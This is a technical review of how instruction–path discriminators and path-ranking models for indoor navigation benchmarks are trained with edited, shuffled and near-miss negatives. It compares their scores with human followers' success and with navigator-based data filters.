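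| All six | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 73.5 |

Zhao and colleagues used the real instructions from new houses to choose which version of each model to keep, and used the familiar houses as the test. For the edits, they report the best AUC in each column. If "best" means the best point in training for that edit, a row may combine results from several versions of the same model.

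The first row is the baseline. With no edits, every wrong answer is an ordinary mismatch from elsewhere in the batch. (The second loss term then contains only true pairs, so the model can satisfy it by raising $b$ and presumably learns next to nothing from it.)

Even so, the model scores 90.2% on reversals, which put the wrong room at both ends of the path. A model that has learned to tell bedrooms from kitchens can detect a reversal from either end. The model scores 84.9% on random walks, which usually change only one end.

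A viewpoint swap leaves most of the path unchanged, and the baseline drops to 65.3%. A model can reject an ordinary mismatch by encoding roughly which rooms a path contains, so its single path vector need not record whether the fourth viewpoint was beside the table or the sofa. Checking only the first and last viewpoints could account for most of the 65.3%. If a swap is equally likely to hit any viewpoint, a third of the swaps on a six-viewpoint path change the first or last. A scorer that caught all of those and guessed on the rest would get ⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 50%, or about 67%. The similarity between the two figures is only suggestive, because a replacement endpoint is often in the same room as the original, and an endpoint check would miss it.

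It is harder to explain why the wording edits all score about 71% without training. Changing "left" to "right", swapping two landmarks and dropping a clause are very different operations, yet their scores agree to within 0.3 points. Each score also stays between 69.8% and 72.5% in every row where the model did not train on that edit. All three edits may disturb the text in some common way that has little to do with what they change, or the agreement may be a coincidence.

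CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, also learned from ordinary mismatches and shows a similar limit. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024) used CLIP to rank machine-written instructions for 783 paths by their similarity to the photographs along each path. Keeping the top 400 slightly improved a measure of how much content the instructions shared with human-written ones, but not the version of that measure that takes direction into account. The paper attributes this to CLIP's ability to recognise landmarks without understanding direction.

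### Skill on one edit stays with that edit

Training on direction swaps alone raises the score on direction swaps from 71.1% to 89.0%, but the score on entity swaps stays at 72.0%. Training on entity swaps alone gives 92.7% on entity swaps and 70.3% on direction swaps, slightly below the baseline. Phrase swaps follow the same pattern.

Training on wording edits also doesn't help the model with path edits, and training on path edits doesn't help it with wording edits. After training on all three wording edits, the model scores 64.9% on viewpoint swaps, no better than with no edits. After training on all three path edits, it still scores about 71% on the wording edits. If the model had learned to compare each clause with its own step, it should improve on both types, because noticing that the text mentions a table where the path has a sofa takes the same comparison whether the text or the path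 was changed.

Viewpoint swaps and random walks are the one clear exception. Training on viewpoint swaps raises the score on random walks from 84.9% to 94.6%, almost as high as training on random walks themselves. Training on random walks raises the score on viewpoint swaps from 65.3% to 81.7%. One explanation is that both edits force the model to keep more detail about the middle of the path. Another is that both usually leave a detour or a jump, which a model could detect without using the instruction.

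The path reversal result is weak evidence for the second explanation. Reversal leaves no detours or jumps, so this cue shouldn't help there, and training on viewpoint swaps adds only 1.7 points. But no training mixture in the grid gets reversal above 93.3%, so there was little room for improvement. The failure to carry over to wording edits is stronger evidence, because a model that really had more detail about the middle of the path ought to be somewhat better at detecting when the text describes it wrongly. The comparison doesn't include a blind baseline with only the path, which would show which explanation is right.

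The wording edits may leave clues of their own. The direction swap draws on ten sets of words, including forward/backward, front/back and bottom/middle/top. It can turn "walk forward" into "walk backward", which hardly anyone writes in directions for a house, or "on your left" into "on your around". The clues would differ between edits, so a model that relied on them would improve only on the edit it trained on, much as the grid shows.

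### What the edits add on real instructions

Models trained on a single edit score between 68.5% and 72.1% on the real test instructions, compared with 69.7% for training with no edits. Models trained on direction swaps or entity swaps score slightly below that baseline, although Zhao and colleagues designed these edits to imitate speakers' mistakes. Improvements of 18 or 22 points on the edits themselves produced no measurable gain on the real instructions.

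Small differences in this column mean little. The test has 1,700 instructions, about 370 of them poor, so an AUC near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points by a standard approximation. Comparing two models on the same instructions reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the grid has one figure per model and no spread over repeated training runs. Even the 2.4-point gain from viewpoint swaps could be partly luck.

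Training on all six edits together reaches 73.7%, 4 points above the baseline. The gain is 4.4 points in new houses, so it is probably real. It is also larger than the separate results suggest, since the wording edits as a group add 0.7 points on the test and the path edits subtract 0.3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that both wording and path edits matter and that no single edit is effective alone. It is less clear why the combination works so much better. Real errors come in several kinds, and a model that specialises in one may be less sensitive to the others. On five of the six edits, including all three wording edits, the model trained on the full mix is worse than the one trained on that edit alone, but it is better than every single-edit model on real instructions.

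The model also worked well for selecting training data. Zhao and colleagues scored all 170,000 or so pairs from one speaker and trained followers on the highest-scoring fractions, starting at 1%. Over three runs each, these followers consistently did better than followers trained on random samples of the same size. Huang and colleagues, however, had found that random samples did better than the top-ranked pairs at 1% and 2%. The newer model therefore seems to rank real machine-written directions more usefully, though the two studies also used different followers.

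The errors in this test come from two speakers from 2018 and 2019. Newer generators can do much better. *VTInstructor* (2026) gave its machine-written directions to a fixed follower in a version of R2R with continuous movement, and the follower reached the goal 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for human-written directions. With directions from Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, the follower succeeded 21.7% of the time, so some newer models still write bad directions. But those directions may not go wrong in the ways that the 2021 edits imitate.

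### High scores on edits and poor scores on real instructions

The most worrying result comes from varying the loss. Every model below was trained on all six kinds of edit. The first is the 2019 network, which Zhao and colleagues retrained for comparison, and the last is the full model from the grid.

| Model | Direction swap | Entity swap | Phrase swap | Viewpoint swap | Random walk | Path reversal | Real, familiar houses | Real, new houses |
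|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 network | 80.3 | 89.4 | 80.9 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Cross-entropy only | 89.5 | 88.4 | 83.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 87.8 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| Focal only | 89.8 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Contrastive only | 75.1 | 70.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 88.7 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 67.2 |
| Contrastive + cross-entropy | 82.0 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
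| Contrastive + focal | 83.9 | 81.5 | 79.8 | 88.5 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| The same, with paraphrases | 83.1 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| The same, with paraphrases and BERT | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 73.5 |

Trained with only a classification loss, the 2021 network scores between 83.4% and 95.6% on the edits but 57.6% or 59.2% on real instructions, where guessing would give 50%. Testing it only on held-out edits would have made it look excellent. The 2019 network shows the same gap and scores 52.3% on real instructions, so the failure doesn't depend on the new architecture.

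Adding the contrastive loss to the focal loss lowers the score on five of the six edits, by 9 points for entity swaps, but raises the score on real instructions from 59.2% to 68.3%. Only path reversal improves, and it is also the one edit that models learn to detect well from ordinary mismatches. Bad labels can't explain the low scores, since the full model reaches 73.7% on the same instructions. Training the classification-only models for too long doesn't explain them either, because selection already favoured the version of each model that did best on real instructions from new houses.

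This is a warning for any evaluation that relies on edited pairs. *Goal-oriented Navigation Instruction Generation with Tour Video Priors* relies on such edits for its multiple-choice test, but it also has an existing navigation agent follow the generated directions, as a check that doesn't depend on the edits.

### Traces of the editing, or no ordinary mismatches

One possible explanation is that the classification-only models learned to detect editing. During their training, every mismatched pair contained an edit and no true pair did, so a model could classify the pairs by detecting edits instead of judging whether the instruction matched the trajectory. Real bad instructions contain no edits, so the score of a model that relied on traces of editing would fall towards 50% on them.

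Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, make this argument for models that match images with captions. They tested it with "hard positives", small edits that preserve a caption's meaning. If a picture's caption is "cutting board next to pan", changing "next to" to "near" keeps it correct, while changing it to "far from" makes it wrong. A model that understands the caption should score the original and the "near" version above the "far from" version.

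The effect was large for some models. One version of CLIP trained on mismatched edits scored the original above a mismatched replacement 87.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for plain CLIP. When the harmless edit also had to score above the mismatched one, the figures were 48.9% and 46.8%, so the lead fell from 26 points to about 2.

Kamath and colleagues report that the oversensitivity transfers, so that a model trained on one type of edit also marks down harmless edits of another type. In the navigation grid, by contrast, training on one wording edit doesn't change how the model handles the others, which suggests that it learns clues specific to each edit rather than a general sense that something has changed. But the evidence for transfer in captions is thin. Models trained on replacements ranked one correct caption above the mismatch and the other below it in 23.2% of the swap cases,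 only slightly more than the 21.7% for plain CLIP. Models trained on swaps were less oversensitive to replacements than plain CLIP was. And all the single-edit models in the navigation grid used the contrastive loss and paraphrases, so their results can't show what a classification-only model would have carried over from one edit to another.

The paraphrases may also matter here, because they are machine-altered instructions labelled "match", which makes alteration in general a less reliable sign of a mismatch. Adding them raised the real score from 68.3% to 72.2% and changed the wording-edit scores by less than a point. This fits the first explanation, but the paraphrases also multiplied the number of training instructions by almost eight, which might have been enough to produce the gain. In the caption study, adding loose paraphrases to one method barely changed accuracy with harmless edits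 on replacements (from 44.5% to 45.0%) and lowered it on swaps (from 61.6% to 45.4%). Adding small meaning-preserving edits raised it from 55.7% to 58.0% on replacements and from 60.5% to 61.1% on swaps.

The second explanation is a shortage of ordinary mismatches. Zhao and colleagues define the classification loss over only true pairs and edited ones, so a classification-only model never trains on an instruction paired with a path from somewhere else. An edited pair has most of its rooms and objects right, so the model can do well in training without learning what a bathroom looks like. A model that hasn't learned this has little chance of recognizing when a real instruction sends people to the wrong room.

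The problem is clearer in text search. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies models that rank documents for a query. A common method trains these models on a fixed list of hard negatives, such as the wrong documents that a keyword search places near the top. The paper shows that a model can reach zero loss on such a list and still rank the right document behind almost the whole collection, because the loss covers only the documents on the list.

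They found a milder form of this in practice. A model trained on keyword-search negatives ranked a wrong document above a right one 2,432 times, against 659 with random negatives and 679 with other documents from the batch. A method that used both hard and random negatives made 1,128 such errors overall, but the fewest of the four near the top of the ranking, where search users look. So hard negatives can help a model tell similar documents apart after it has learned the easier distinctions, which is also how Huang and colleagues' curriculum worked.

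The contrastive-only model supports this explanation. It was not trained to label edited pairs as mismatches, yet it scores 68.7% on real instructions, slightly above the 68.3% with the focal loss added. In new houses, adding the focal loss raises the score a little, from 67.2% to 68.5%. Before paraphrases and BERT are added, almost all of the model's performance on real instructions comes from learning to tell a path apart from the other paths in the batch.

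Both explanations could be true. Without ordinary mismatches, training does little to make the model connect words with pictures, and traces of editing are easier to learn. The contrastive loss changes both conditions, so its success doesn't show which one mattered, or whether the form of the loss made a difference apart from the extra negatives.

An experiment with four training sets could distinguish these explanations. Each set would contain the six edits, and training would use only the classification loss. One set would add harmless edits labeled "match", one would add ordinary mismatches, one would add both, and one would add neither. If adding harmless edits alone raised the real score to about 68%, traces of editing were the main problem. If only adding ordinary mismatches did so, and the model still marked down harmless edits, the model was detecting traces of editing, but this did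 little damage to the real score.

Harmless wording edits would be easy to build, since "walk past the table" and "go past the table" describe the same movement. Harmless path edits are harder because moving a viewpoint a metre to one side might hide the table behind a door frame, and someone would have to look at the photographs to check.

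## Whether the 2021 scores agree with people who follow the instructions

The scores on real instructions are based on an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues asked people to follow the directions. They also tested the three wording edits on people, which shows how much an edited instruction misleads someone trying to find the way.

### How people coped with edited directions

Thirty-seven English speakers made 11,886 attempts to follow instructions, with three people trying each instruction. Each attempt started at the first viewpoint of a path, and the person could look in any direction and move between panoramas. Some instructions came from two speaker models, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, and others from Crafty, a program that fills in sentence templates using the labels of nearby objects. Zhao and colleagues also had people write 340 new instructions, then made direction-swapped,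 entity-swapped and phrase-swapped versions of them.

All results in the table are for the same 340 paths. The last column is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled, averaged over successful attempts. It equals the published SPL divided by the published success rate, because SPL averages the same ratio over all attempts and counts each failure as 0.

| Instructions | Reached the goal | Rating by followers (1–5) | Time | Efficiency when successful |
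|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, intact | 75.1% | 4.25 | 54 s | 86% |
| Human, phrase swap | 62.6% | 3.85 | 58 s | 82% |
| Human, direction swap | 58.9% | 3.67 | 61 s | 81% |
| Human, entity swap | 51.3% | 3.33 | 63 s | 83% |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 3.83 | 42 s | 84% |
| Crafty | 43.6% | 3.48 | 70 s | 80% |
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 3.64 | 43 s | 84% |

The edits lower the success rate, but by much less than the label "mismatch" implies. People still succeeded in half of their attempts after an entity swap, the most damaging of the three edits. After a phrase swap, the success rate was five sixths of the rate for intact instructions.

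People can reach the goal with an edited instruction for two reasons. The edit may have left the instruction true, as when a phrase swap only deletes the clause about the dining table, so the pair is a false negative. Or the edit may have made the instruction wrong in a way that people can correct. For example, someone who is told to turn right out of the bedroom and finds a wall there will turn left and carry on to the fridge.

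A false negative trains the discriminator to reject a good pair, but an instruction that people can repair is still a proper hard negative because it describes one step wrongly.

The success rates barely constrain how common each case is. If every unrepaired error made the follower fail, they would be consistent with anything from no false negatives to 83% of phrase swaps being false negatives. The other columns help a little. Ratings fell after every edit, and followers took longer and travelled less directly even when they succeeded, so a fair number of them must have run into an error and worked around it. Phrase swaps probably produce the most false negatives, since deleting or repeating a clause can leave every remaining statement true, while replacing "left" with "right" seldom does.

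The importance of the endpoint could also help explain this pattern. When a phrase swap shuffles sentences, it leaves the last one, which usually gives the stopping point, in place. An entity swap can replace the final landmark and send people to the wrong place.

Zhao and colleagues mixed the edited instructions in with the rest without marking them, and performance stayed flat throughout the experiment, so people didn't simply learn to undo the edits. However, the new instructions average 54 words, compared with 29 in R2R. A longer instruction gives a follower more correct details to use when one is wrong, so the trials may overstate how well people would cope with the edited R2R instructions in the training set. Nobody tested the path edits on people.

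Followers rated EnvDrop's directions higher than the direction-swapped and entity-swapped ones, although EnvDrop's led fewer of them to the goal. One explanation is that an edited instruction is accurate except at one point, where it contradicts itself or the building, so the error is easy to notice. A speaker model, by contrast, can describe a wrong route smoothly. If this explanation is right, the edits differ from real errors even for human readers, and it is less surprising that a model trained on one kind of error does poorly on the other.

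### A quality label based on the endpoint

The test accepts a machine-written instruction if at least two of three people reach the goal, and many of the edited instructions would pass too. If every direction-swapped instruction had a 58.9% chance of success on each attempt, about 63% of them would pass. The same calculation gives 69% for phrase swaps and 52% for entity swaps. The real shares depend on how much instructions differ in difficulty, but the test would accept roughly half or more of the wording edits that training treats as mismatches.

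A model that checked every step perfectly would be penalized on this test for giving a low score to an instruction with one wrong turn in the middle, if that instruction was labeled "good" because two people had found their way anyway. A model that compared only the last room with the last sentence could still do fairly well. A high AUC on real instructions shows that a model can predict to some extent whether people will arrive, which is useful, but it doesn't establish that the model checks whether each step matches the instruction.

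Recent navigation agents can reach the goal by a route that differs greatly from the reference path. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, had a general-purpose model follow 100 R2R instructions three times in a version of the benchmark with continuous movement. In about 9% of the successful runs, the route scored below 50% on nDTW, a measure of agreement with the reference path. In one of these runs, the agent went into a wrong bedroom, came back through the kitchen and stopped 0.7 metres from the goal. A label based only on the endpoint would not distinguish that run from other successes. Dai and colleagues also point out that nDTW measures agreement with a path and doesn't verify individual steps of the instruction.

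The 2021 test has another weakness because it assumes that all the original R2R instructions are good. Of its 1,700 instructions, 1,020 are human-written and 680 machine-written, and 78% of the total count as good. So every bad instruction is machine-written, while about 77% of the good ones are human-written. A scorer that gave 1 to human writing and 0 to machine writing, without looking at any path, would reach an AUC of about 88%. The full model reached 73.7%. It never trained on the speakers' output, so it couldn't learn this cue directly, but some of its score could still come from a preference for human phrasing.

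The assumption also favors the human instructions. If people reached the goal in 75.1% of attempts to follow newly written directions, at least 15% of those directions would probably fail the two-out-of-three rule.

### Single instructions and whole systems

Rank correlations avoid the style problem when they are restricted to machine-written instructions. Zhao and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the probability that the metric and the human outcome rank two randomly drawn instructions the same way, minus the probability that they rank them oppositely. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.25 means that the metric ranks 62.5% of pairs correctly. Three attempts are a noisy measure of an instruction, so even an excellent metric would have a $\tau$ well below 1.

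The 2021 paper compares the discriminator with a score from three navigation agents, trained from different random starting points. The score is the agents' average SPL when they follow the instruction. The paper also compares the discriminator with two text metrics, SPICE and BERTScore. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in an instruction with those in human-written references, and BERTScore compares the word vectors. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

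| Metric | Success, all instructions | Rating, all instructions | Success, machine-written only | Rating, machine-written only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.22 to 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Three agents | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| SPICE | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

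On machine-written instructions, the discriminator predicts success about as well as the three agents do, and it predicts people's ratings better than the agents do. This is the best evidence that it has learned something about real errors. However, its lead over BERTScore is small, even though BERTScore doesn't use photographs. BERTScore does need reference instructions, which the discriminator doesn't.

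Over all instructions, the agents predict success better than the discriminator does. Zhao and colleagues state in their introduction that the discriminator outperforms the agent-based scores on single instructions, but this is clearly true only for the ratings.

Ranking whole systems works much less well. This test gives each of nine sets of instructions one average score and checks whether the averages fall in the same order as the success rates. The interval for the correlation is −0.17 to 0.50 for the discriminator and −0.33 to 0.39 for the three agents, so neither rules out a correlation of zero. Both do correlate with the average ratings, at 0.44 to 0.72 for the discriminator and 0.33 to 0.61 for the agents.

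Averaging a system's scores normally cancels random errors, but it can't remove an error that all of the system's instructions share. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to style, because the discriminator and the agents learned from R2R, while the nine sets include Crafty's templates, edited text and instructions from a different pool of writers. If a model gives Crafty's 71-word instructions low scores because nothing in R2R looks like them, averaging over 340 of them preserves the penalty. Nine sets also give only 36 pairs to rank. SPICE was nearly useless on single instructions but did best on system averages, with a correlation of 0.44 to 0.78 with average SPL.

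### From a discriminator to a navigator as filter

The discriminator works best when ranking single instructions in one style, which is mostly what choosing training data involves. That may be why followers trained on its top-ranked Speaker-Follower pairs did better than those trained on random samples. The advantage was larger when followers trained only on machine-written pairs, but they normally train on the human-written R2R pairs too, so the practical gain is smaller.

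The three agents did about as well as the discriminator on single instructions, which suggests using a navigator as the filter instead. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* does this. A generator writes instructions for about three million unlabelled paths, and a navigator trains on the resulting pairs. The method then runs the navigator on each instruction and keeps the pair if the navigator retraces the original path. The best pairs train a better generator, which rewrites the rejected instructions for the next round.

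No mismatched pairs are needed, so traces of editing can't become a shortcut. The comparison between text and path turns into a comparison between two paths. For the navigator's own training data, the requirement is an nDTW of at least 0.9:

$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{D}{3M}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of points on the reference path, and $D$ is the total distance in metres between the two paths' points when they are matched in order as closely as possible. For a path of six viewpoints, a threshold of 0.9 allows $D$ to be at most about 1.9 metres. Stopping one viewpoint early adds about 2.25 metres, which is usually enough to fail.

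The generator's training data must have an SPL of 1, which is a looser requirement than the paper suggests when it calls this a perfect match. Suppose a generated instruction for the path A–B–C–D leaves out the fridge and ends at the dining table. The navigator stops at C, about two metres short of D. Because it is within 3 metres of the goal and has made no detour, its SPL is 1 and the incomplete instruction passes.

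The earlier CLIP ranking of instructions for 783 paths was part of a comparison between CLIP, this filter and Mantis, the multimodal model on which the generator is built. The first two columns below show how similar each scorer's top 400 instructions are to human-written ones (SPICE-D is the version of SPICE that takes direction into account). The last column shows results for a new generator trained on the pairs each scorer selected. The generator rated its own output in this second test.

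| Scorer | SPICE, top 400 | SPICE-D, top 400 | SPICE, next generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.7 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
| CLIP | 24.4 | 28.7 | 23.9 |
| Mantis, or the generator itself | 23.6 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
| Navigator (nDTW) | 25.4 | 30.6 | 25.2 |

The navigator does best in both comparisons, but the first has a confound. Each path has only one instruction, so picking 400 instructions also means picking 400 paths. The navigator may pick more short, simple paths, for which any generator writes something close to the human version. The last column is more convincing because every generator describes the same test paths. Neither comparison included a discriminator trained on hard negatives or had people follow the instructions.

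### Errors that a navigator can miss

A navigator can retrace a path without using all of the instruction. If the bedroom opens onto a hallway that leads only to the kitchen, the navigator can succeed with just "Stop by the fridge", even if the second sentence mentions a fish tank that isn't there. A learned preference for shortest routes makes this easier on R2R paths. To measure how much the filter depends on the middle of each instruction, one could delete it and count how many pairs still pass.

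Current navigators probably miss some wording errors. *Navigating the Nuances* (2024) tested navigators on separate types of instruction and found little progress in understanding numbers and strong biases in handling directions. A navigator that ignores "second" in "the second door" will often pass an instruction that should have said "third".

The flywheel adds another problem, because in each round the navigator judges the same generated pairs it trained on. It could memorize some of the paths. It could also learn the generator's habits, so that if the generator often calls a sofa a bed, the navigator learns to stop at sofas when the text mentions a bed. Fine-tuning on human-written R2R instructions partly counteracts this. Training the navigator on half of the buildings and using it to filter the other half would be cleaner.

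The paper argues that its data teach models to follow instructions step by step, and cites results on R4R, a benchmark that joins R2R paths so that the reference route is no longer the shortest. The success rate rose from 47.8% for the best earlier method to 64.4%. Most of the gain seems to be in reaching the goal, since nDTW, which measures agreement with the reference route, rose only from 54.0% to 56.5%.

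### Later versions of the filter

*CorrectNav* (2025) assumes the instruction–path pairs are correct, lets the navigator follow the instructions, and finds where the navigator strays too far from the reference path. It uses those places as training data to correct the navigator. The flywheel instead treats this kind of deviation as a sign of a bad instruction, but the deviation alone doesn't show whether the instruction or the navigator is at fault.

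RSI-Nav, from *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is a closer successor. One model both writes the instructions and follows them. RSI-Nav keeps each instruction and its path if the model stops within 3 metres of the goal and its SPL reaches a fixed threshold, and it updates the model after every 16,384 paths. In new buildings with continuous movement, the model's success rate on R2R instructions rose from 52.9% to 68.6% over the whole process. The experiments vary how often the model updates and what it trains on, but none omits the filter, so the filter's share of this gain is unknown.

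The acceptance rule is weaker than the flywheel's nDTW test because it doesn't compare the model's route with the original path. An accepted instruction goes back into training with the original path even if the model took a different route of similar length. Li and colleagues argue that efficient arrival at the same goal is a reasonable check on the instruction. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that every landmark or spatial relation is correct, and that such errors can carry over into later updates. They also acknowledge that a model judging its own instructions may reinforce its biases. The filter may also remove correct instructions that are hard for the model to follow.

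Results from Li and colleagues give another reason to distrust text similarity. They had their generator and the flywheel's describe the same paths, then trained identical navigators on the two sets of instructions. The navigator trained on their generator's instructions had a higher success rate (41.3% against 36.8%), even though their generator had a lower SPICE score (20.1 against 26.2). The SPICE scores come from different kinds of images and are only roughly comparable. Their generator had not yet been through the filtering loop, so the result supports training one model on both tasks but provides little evidence about the filter.

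Li and colleagues suggest adding checks of meaning and some human evaluation. The scoring system from He and colleagues already checks meaning. Besides giving an overall matching score, it uses language models to assess separately whether the actions, scenes and objects in an instruction agree with the trajectory. An invented fish tank could then count against an instruction even when a navigator following it reaches the fridge.

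## Path-ranking transformers: near-miss, shuffled and optimised negatives

The flywheel uses a navigator to avoid the need for negatives. A navigator can also supply them, because each path on which it fails is a mismatch with the instruction that nobody had to design. *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* trained its multiple-choice model, VLN-BERT, on such failures in 2020. Later path-ranking models use the same set-up with additional negatives.

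### Near misses from beam search

VLN-BERT works in a building that the agent has already explored. For each instruction, a follower model generates up to 30 candidate paths using beam search, which extends several promising paths at each step instead of only the best one. Over 99% of these candidate sets contain a path that reaches the goal, so they hardly limit what a ranker can achieve.

VLN-BERT ranks paths with a transformer, a network in which every part of the input can draw on every other part. One stream takes the words, another takes up to 100 image regions per panorama, and the two exchange information. Unlike the 2021 dual encoder, VLN-BERT can therefore compare the words "dining table" directly with the region that shows the table. Each region comes with its panorama's place in the path and its heading relative to where the agent is facing and where it goes next, so the model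 has the information it needs to check order and turns.

For each instruction, training draws one successful path and three failed ones from the candidates. With $s_1$ as the score of the successful path, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}}$$

A model that gives all four paths the same score has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39.

These failures are harder to reject than random paths from the same building, because they start in the right place and the follower scored each one as a likely reading of the instruction. A typical failed path might leave the bedroom by the right door, pass the table and then stop in the wrong place.

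Candidates count as successes under R2R's 3-metre rule, so only the stopping point matters. In the bedroom-to-fridge example, suppose that the hallway also leads into a study, E, with a second door near the sofa at G. The follower proposes A–B–E–G–D, which goes through the study and past the sofa to the fridge. This path is a success even though it never passes the dining table. The follower also proposes A–B–C–H, which passes the dining table as instructed but is a failure because it ends at a back door 4 metres from the fridge.

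A scorer that weighs every step might give 1 to the detour, 2 to the path that overshoots and 0 to the other two failures, for a loss of 1.49, which is worse than guessing. A scorer that uses only the last viewpoint might give 2 to the detour and 0 to the other three, for a loss of 0.34. The endpoint was only a shortcut to the label in the earlier constructions, but here it defines the label, so training on this example would push a model away from matching the path to the instruction step by step.

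Long detours of this kind are probably uncommon. Dividing VLN-BERT's SPL in new houses by its success rate gives about 93%, so the successful paths it chooses are mostly close to the shortest route. But this doesn't make training any more likely to teach the model to use the middle of a path, because if the right ending nearly always comes with the right route, the model can identify the right path by checking only the ending.

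The middle of an instruction matters when the last sentence fits several places. In a house with three bathrooms, "stop in the bathroom" doesn't identify a path without the sentences before it. Near misses should include such cases, because a follower that takes one wrong turn can easily end up in a similar room.

In *Airbert*, Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021) roughly estimate how much the near misses help. They fine-tuned VLN-BERT and their own ranker, Airbert, with shortest paths between random viewpoints in place of the beam-search candidates. The success rate in new houses fell from 59.3% to 57.2% for VLN-BERT and from 68.5% to 65.6% for Airbert. If the two versions of each model chose among the same test candidates, training on near misses added two or three percentage points.

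Pretraining added far more. VLN-BERT reached 30.5% with no pretraining, 50.0% after pretraining on text and then R2R pairs, and 59.3% when a stage on 3.3 million captioned web images was added between the two. Hard negatives help little when the model can't recognise the objects an instruction mentions, such as a dining table.

The evidence about which cues VLN-BERT uses consists of three examples. Each compares how strongly the score responds to each image region before and after a phrase is deleted from the instruction. In one, deleting the phrase about stopping next to the fridge makes the regions showing the fridge matter less and those showing the stairs matter more. The model evidently connects the word with the object, but that path ends at the fridge, so a model that checked only endpoints would also respond to it.

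### Shuffled pairs from rental listings

Airbert learns from Airbnb listings, which supplied 1.4 million indoor photographs and 0.7 million captions. Guhur and colleagues draw four to seven photographs from one listing and treat them as a path. They make the instruction by joining the captions or by replacing the nouns in a real R2R instruction with phrases from the captions. One such instruction begins "exit extra guest room and turn left".

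The shuffling loss then changes the order of either the photographs or the captions. During pretraining, each matched pair $X^+$ competes with nine shuffled versions $X^-_n$, and $f$ is the model's score:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(X^+)}}{e^{f(X^+)}+\sum_n e^{f(X^-_n)}}$$

The 2019 discriminator could partly detect reordered paths by their jumps. Shuffled listings avoid this problem because the photographs were already in random order. No order looks more like a walk through the house than another, so the model has to compare the photographs with the text.

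The model still doesn't have to compare all the captions and photographs. Partial reordering kept both ends of the path in place, but this shuffle can move any photograph. If every wrong order is equally likely, about 96% to 98% of shuffles move the first or last photograph, so a model could do well by checking only whether those two match their captions. When Guhur and colleagues apply the same loss to real R2R paths in fine-tuning, the shuffled paths again contain jumps.

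| Where they added shuffling | Success without | Success with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on listings | 64.21% | 66.52% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on R2R, after shuffling in pretraining | 66.52% | 66.90% | 0.4 |
| Every stage, with machine-written directions as extra data | 65.52% | 68.67% | 3.1 |

All the figures are for new houses. The split has 2,349 instructions, so a success rate near 66% has a standard error of about one point, and the 0.4-point gain amounts to nine instructions. The other two gains are large enough to take seriously, though Guhur and colleagues also used this split to choose which version of each model to keep.

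The 2.3-point gain may not come from learning about order. Without the shuffling loss, pretraining on listings only trains the model to fill in hidden words and image regions. Adding shuffled pairs introduces two tasks at once, judging whether a text and a path belong together and judging whether the order is right. A model pretrained on listings with captions from other houses as negatives would show how much of the gain comes from matching alone, but the comparison doesn't include one.

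Guhur and colleagues also tried several additions to VLN-BERT's fine-tuning, one at a time:

| Addition | Success in new houses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.26% |
| Two more failed paths | 59.11% |
| An extra loss that draws attention to key words, with no new negatives | 61.37% |
| Two instructions with key words replaced by a model's suggestions | 61.63% |
| Two shuffled paths | 61.98% |

Adding more failed paths didn't help. VLN-BERT already trains on three per instruction, and two more of the same kind are also labelled by their endpoints. Shuffled paths add a different criterion, the order of the path.

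But the last three rows are within 0.61 points of one another, or 14 instructions, too close to rank. The loss on key words achieves nearly the same gain without adding negatives or teaching order. Shuffling has a practical advantage, though, because it needs neither a parser to find the key words nor another model to replace them.

### One correct instruction against ten altered ones

Guhur and colleagues claim that earlier models become confused when someone swaps or replaces the noun phrases in an instruction. To test this, they took each matched pair and made ten altered versions of its instruction. The model had to give the original the highest score of the eleven, which would happen 9.1% of the time by chance. They ran the test with three kinds of alteration: replacing noun phrases with others, such as "bedroom" with "sofa"; swapping noun phrases within the instruction; and exchanging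 left and right. These are the results in new houses:

| Model | Nouns replaced | Nouns swapped | Left and right exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLN-BERT | 58.7% | 52.3% | 45.3% |
| Airbert | 66.6% | 61.1% | 49.8% |

VLN-BERT scores well above chance but ranks at least one of the ten altered instructions above the original about half the time, so the claim holds. The percentages look worse than AUCs would, because a single loss in ten comparisons counts as a failure. If the comparisons were independent, a model that won 94% of them would win all ten only 54% of the time. But they share an instruction and a path, so they aren't independent, and 52.3% on swapped nouns could correspond to winning anywhere from 52% to 95% of single comparisons.

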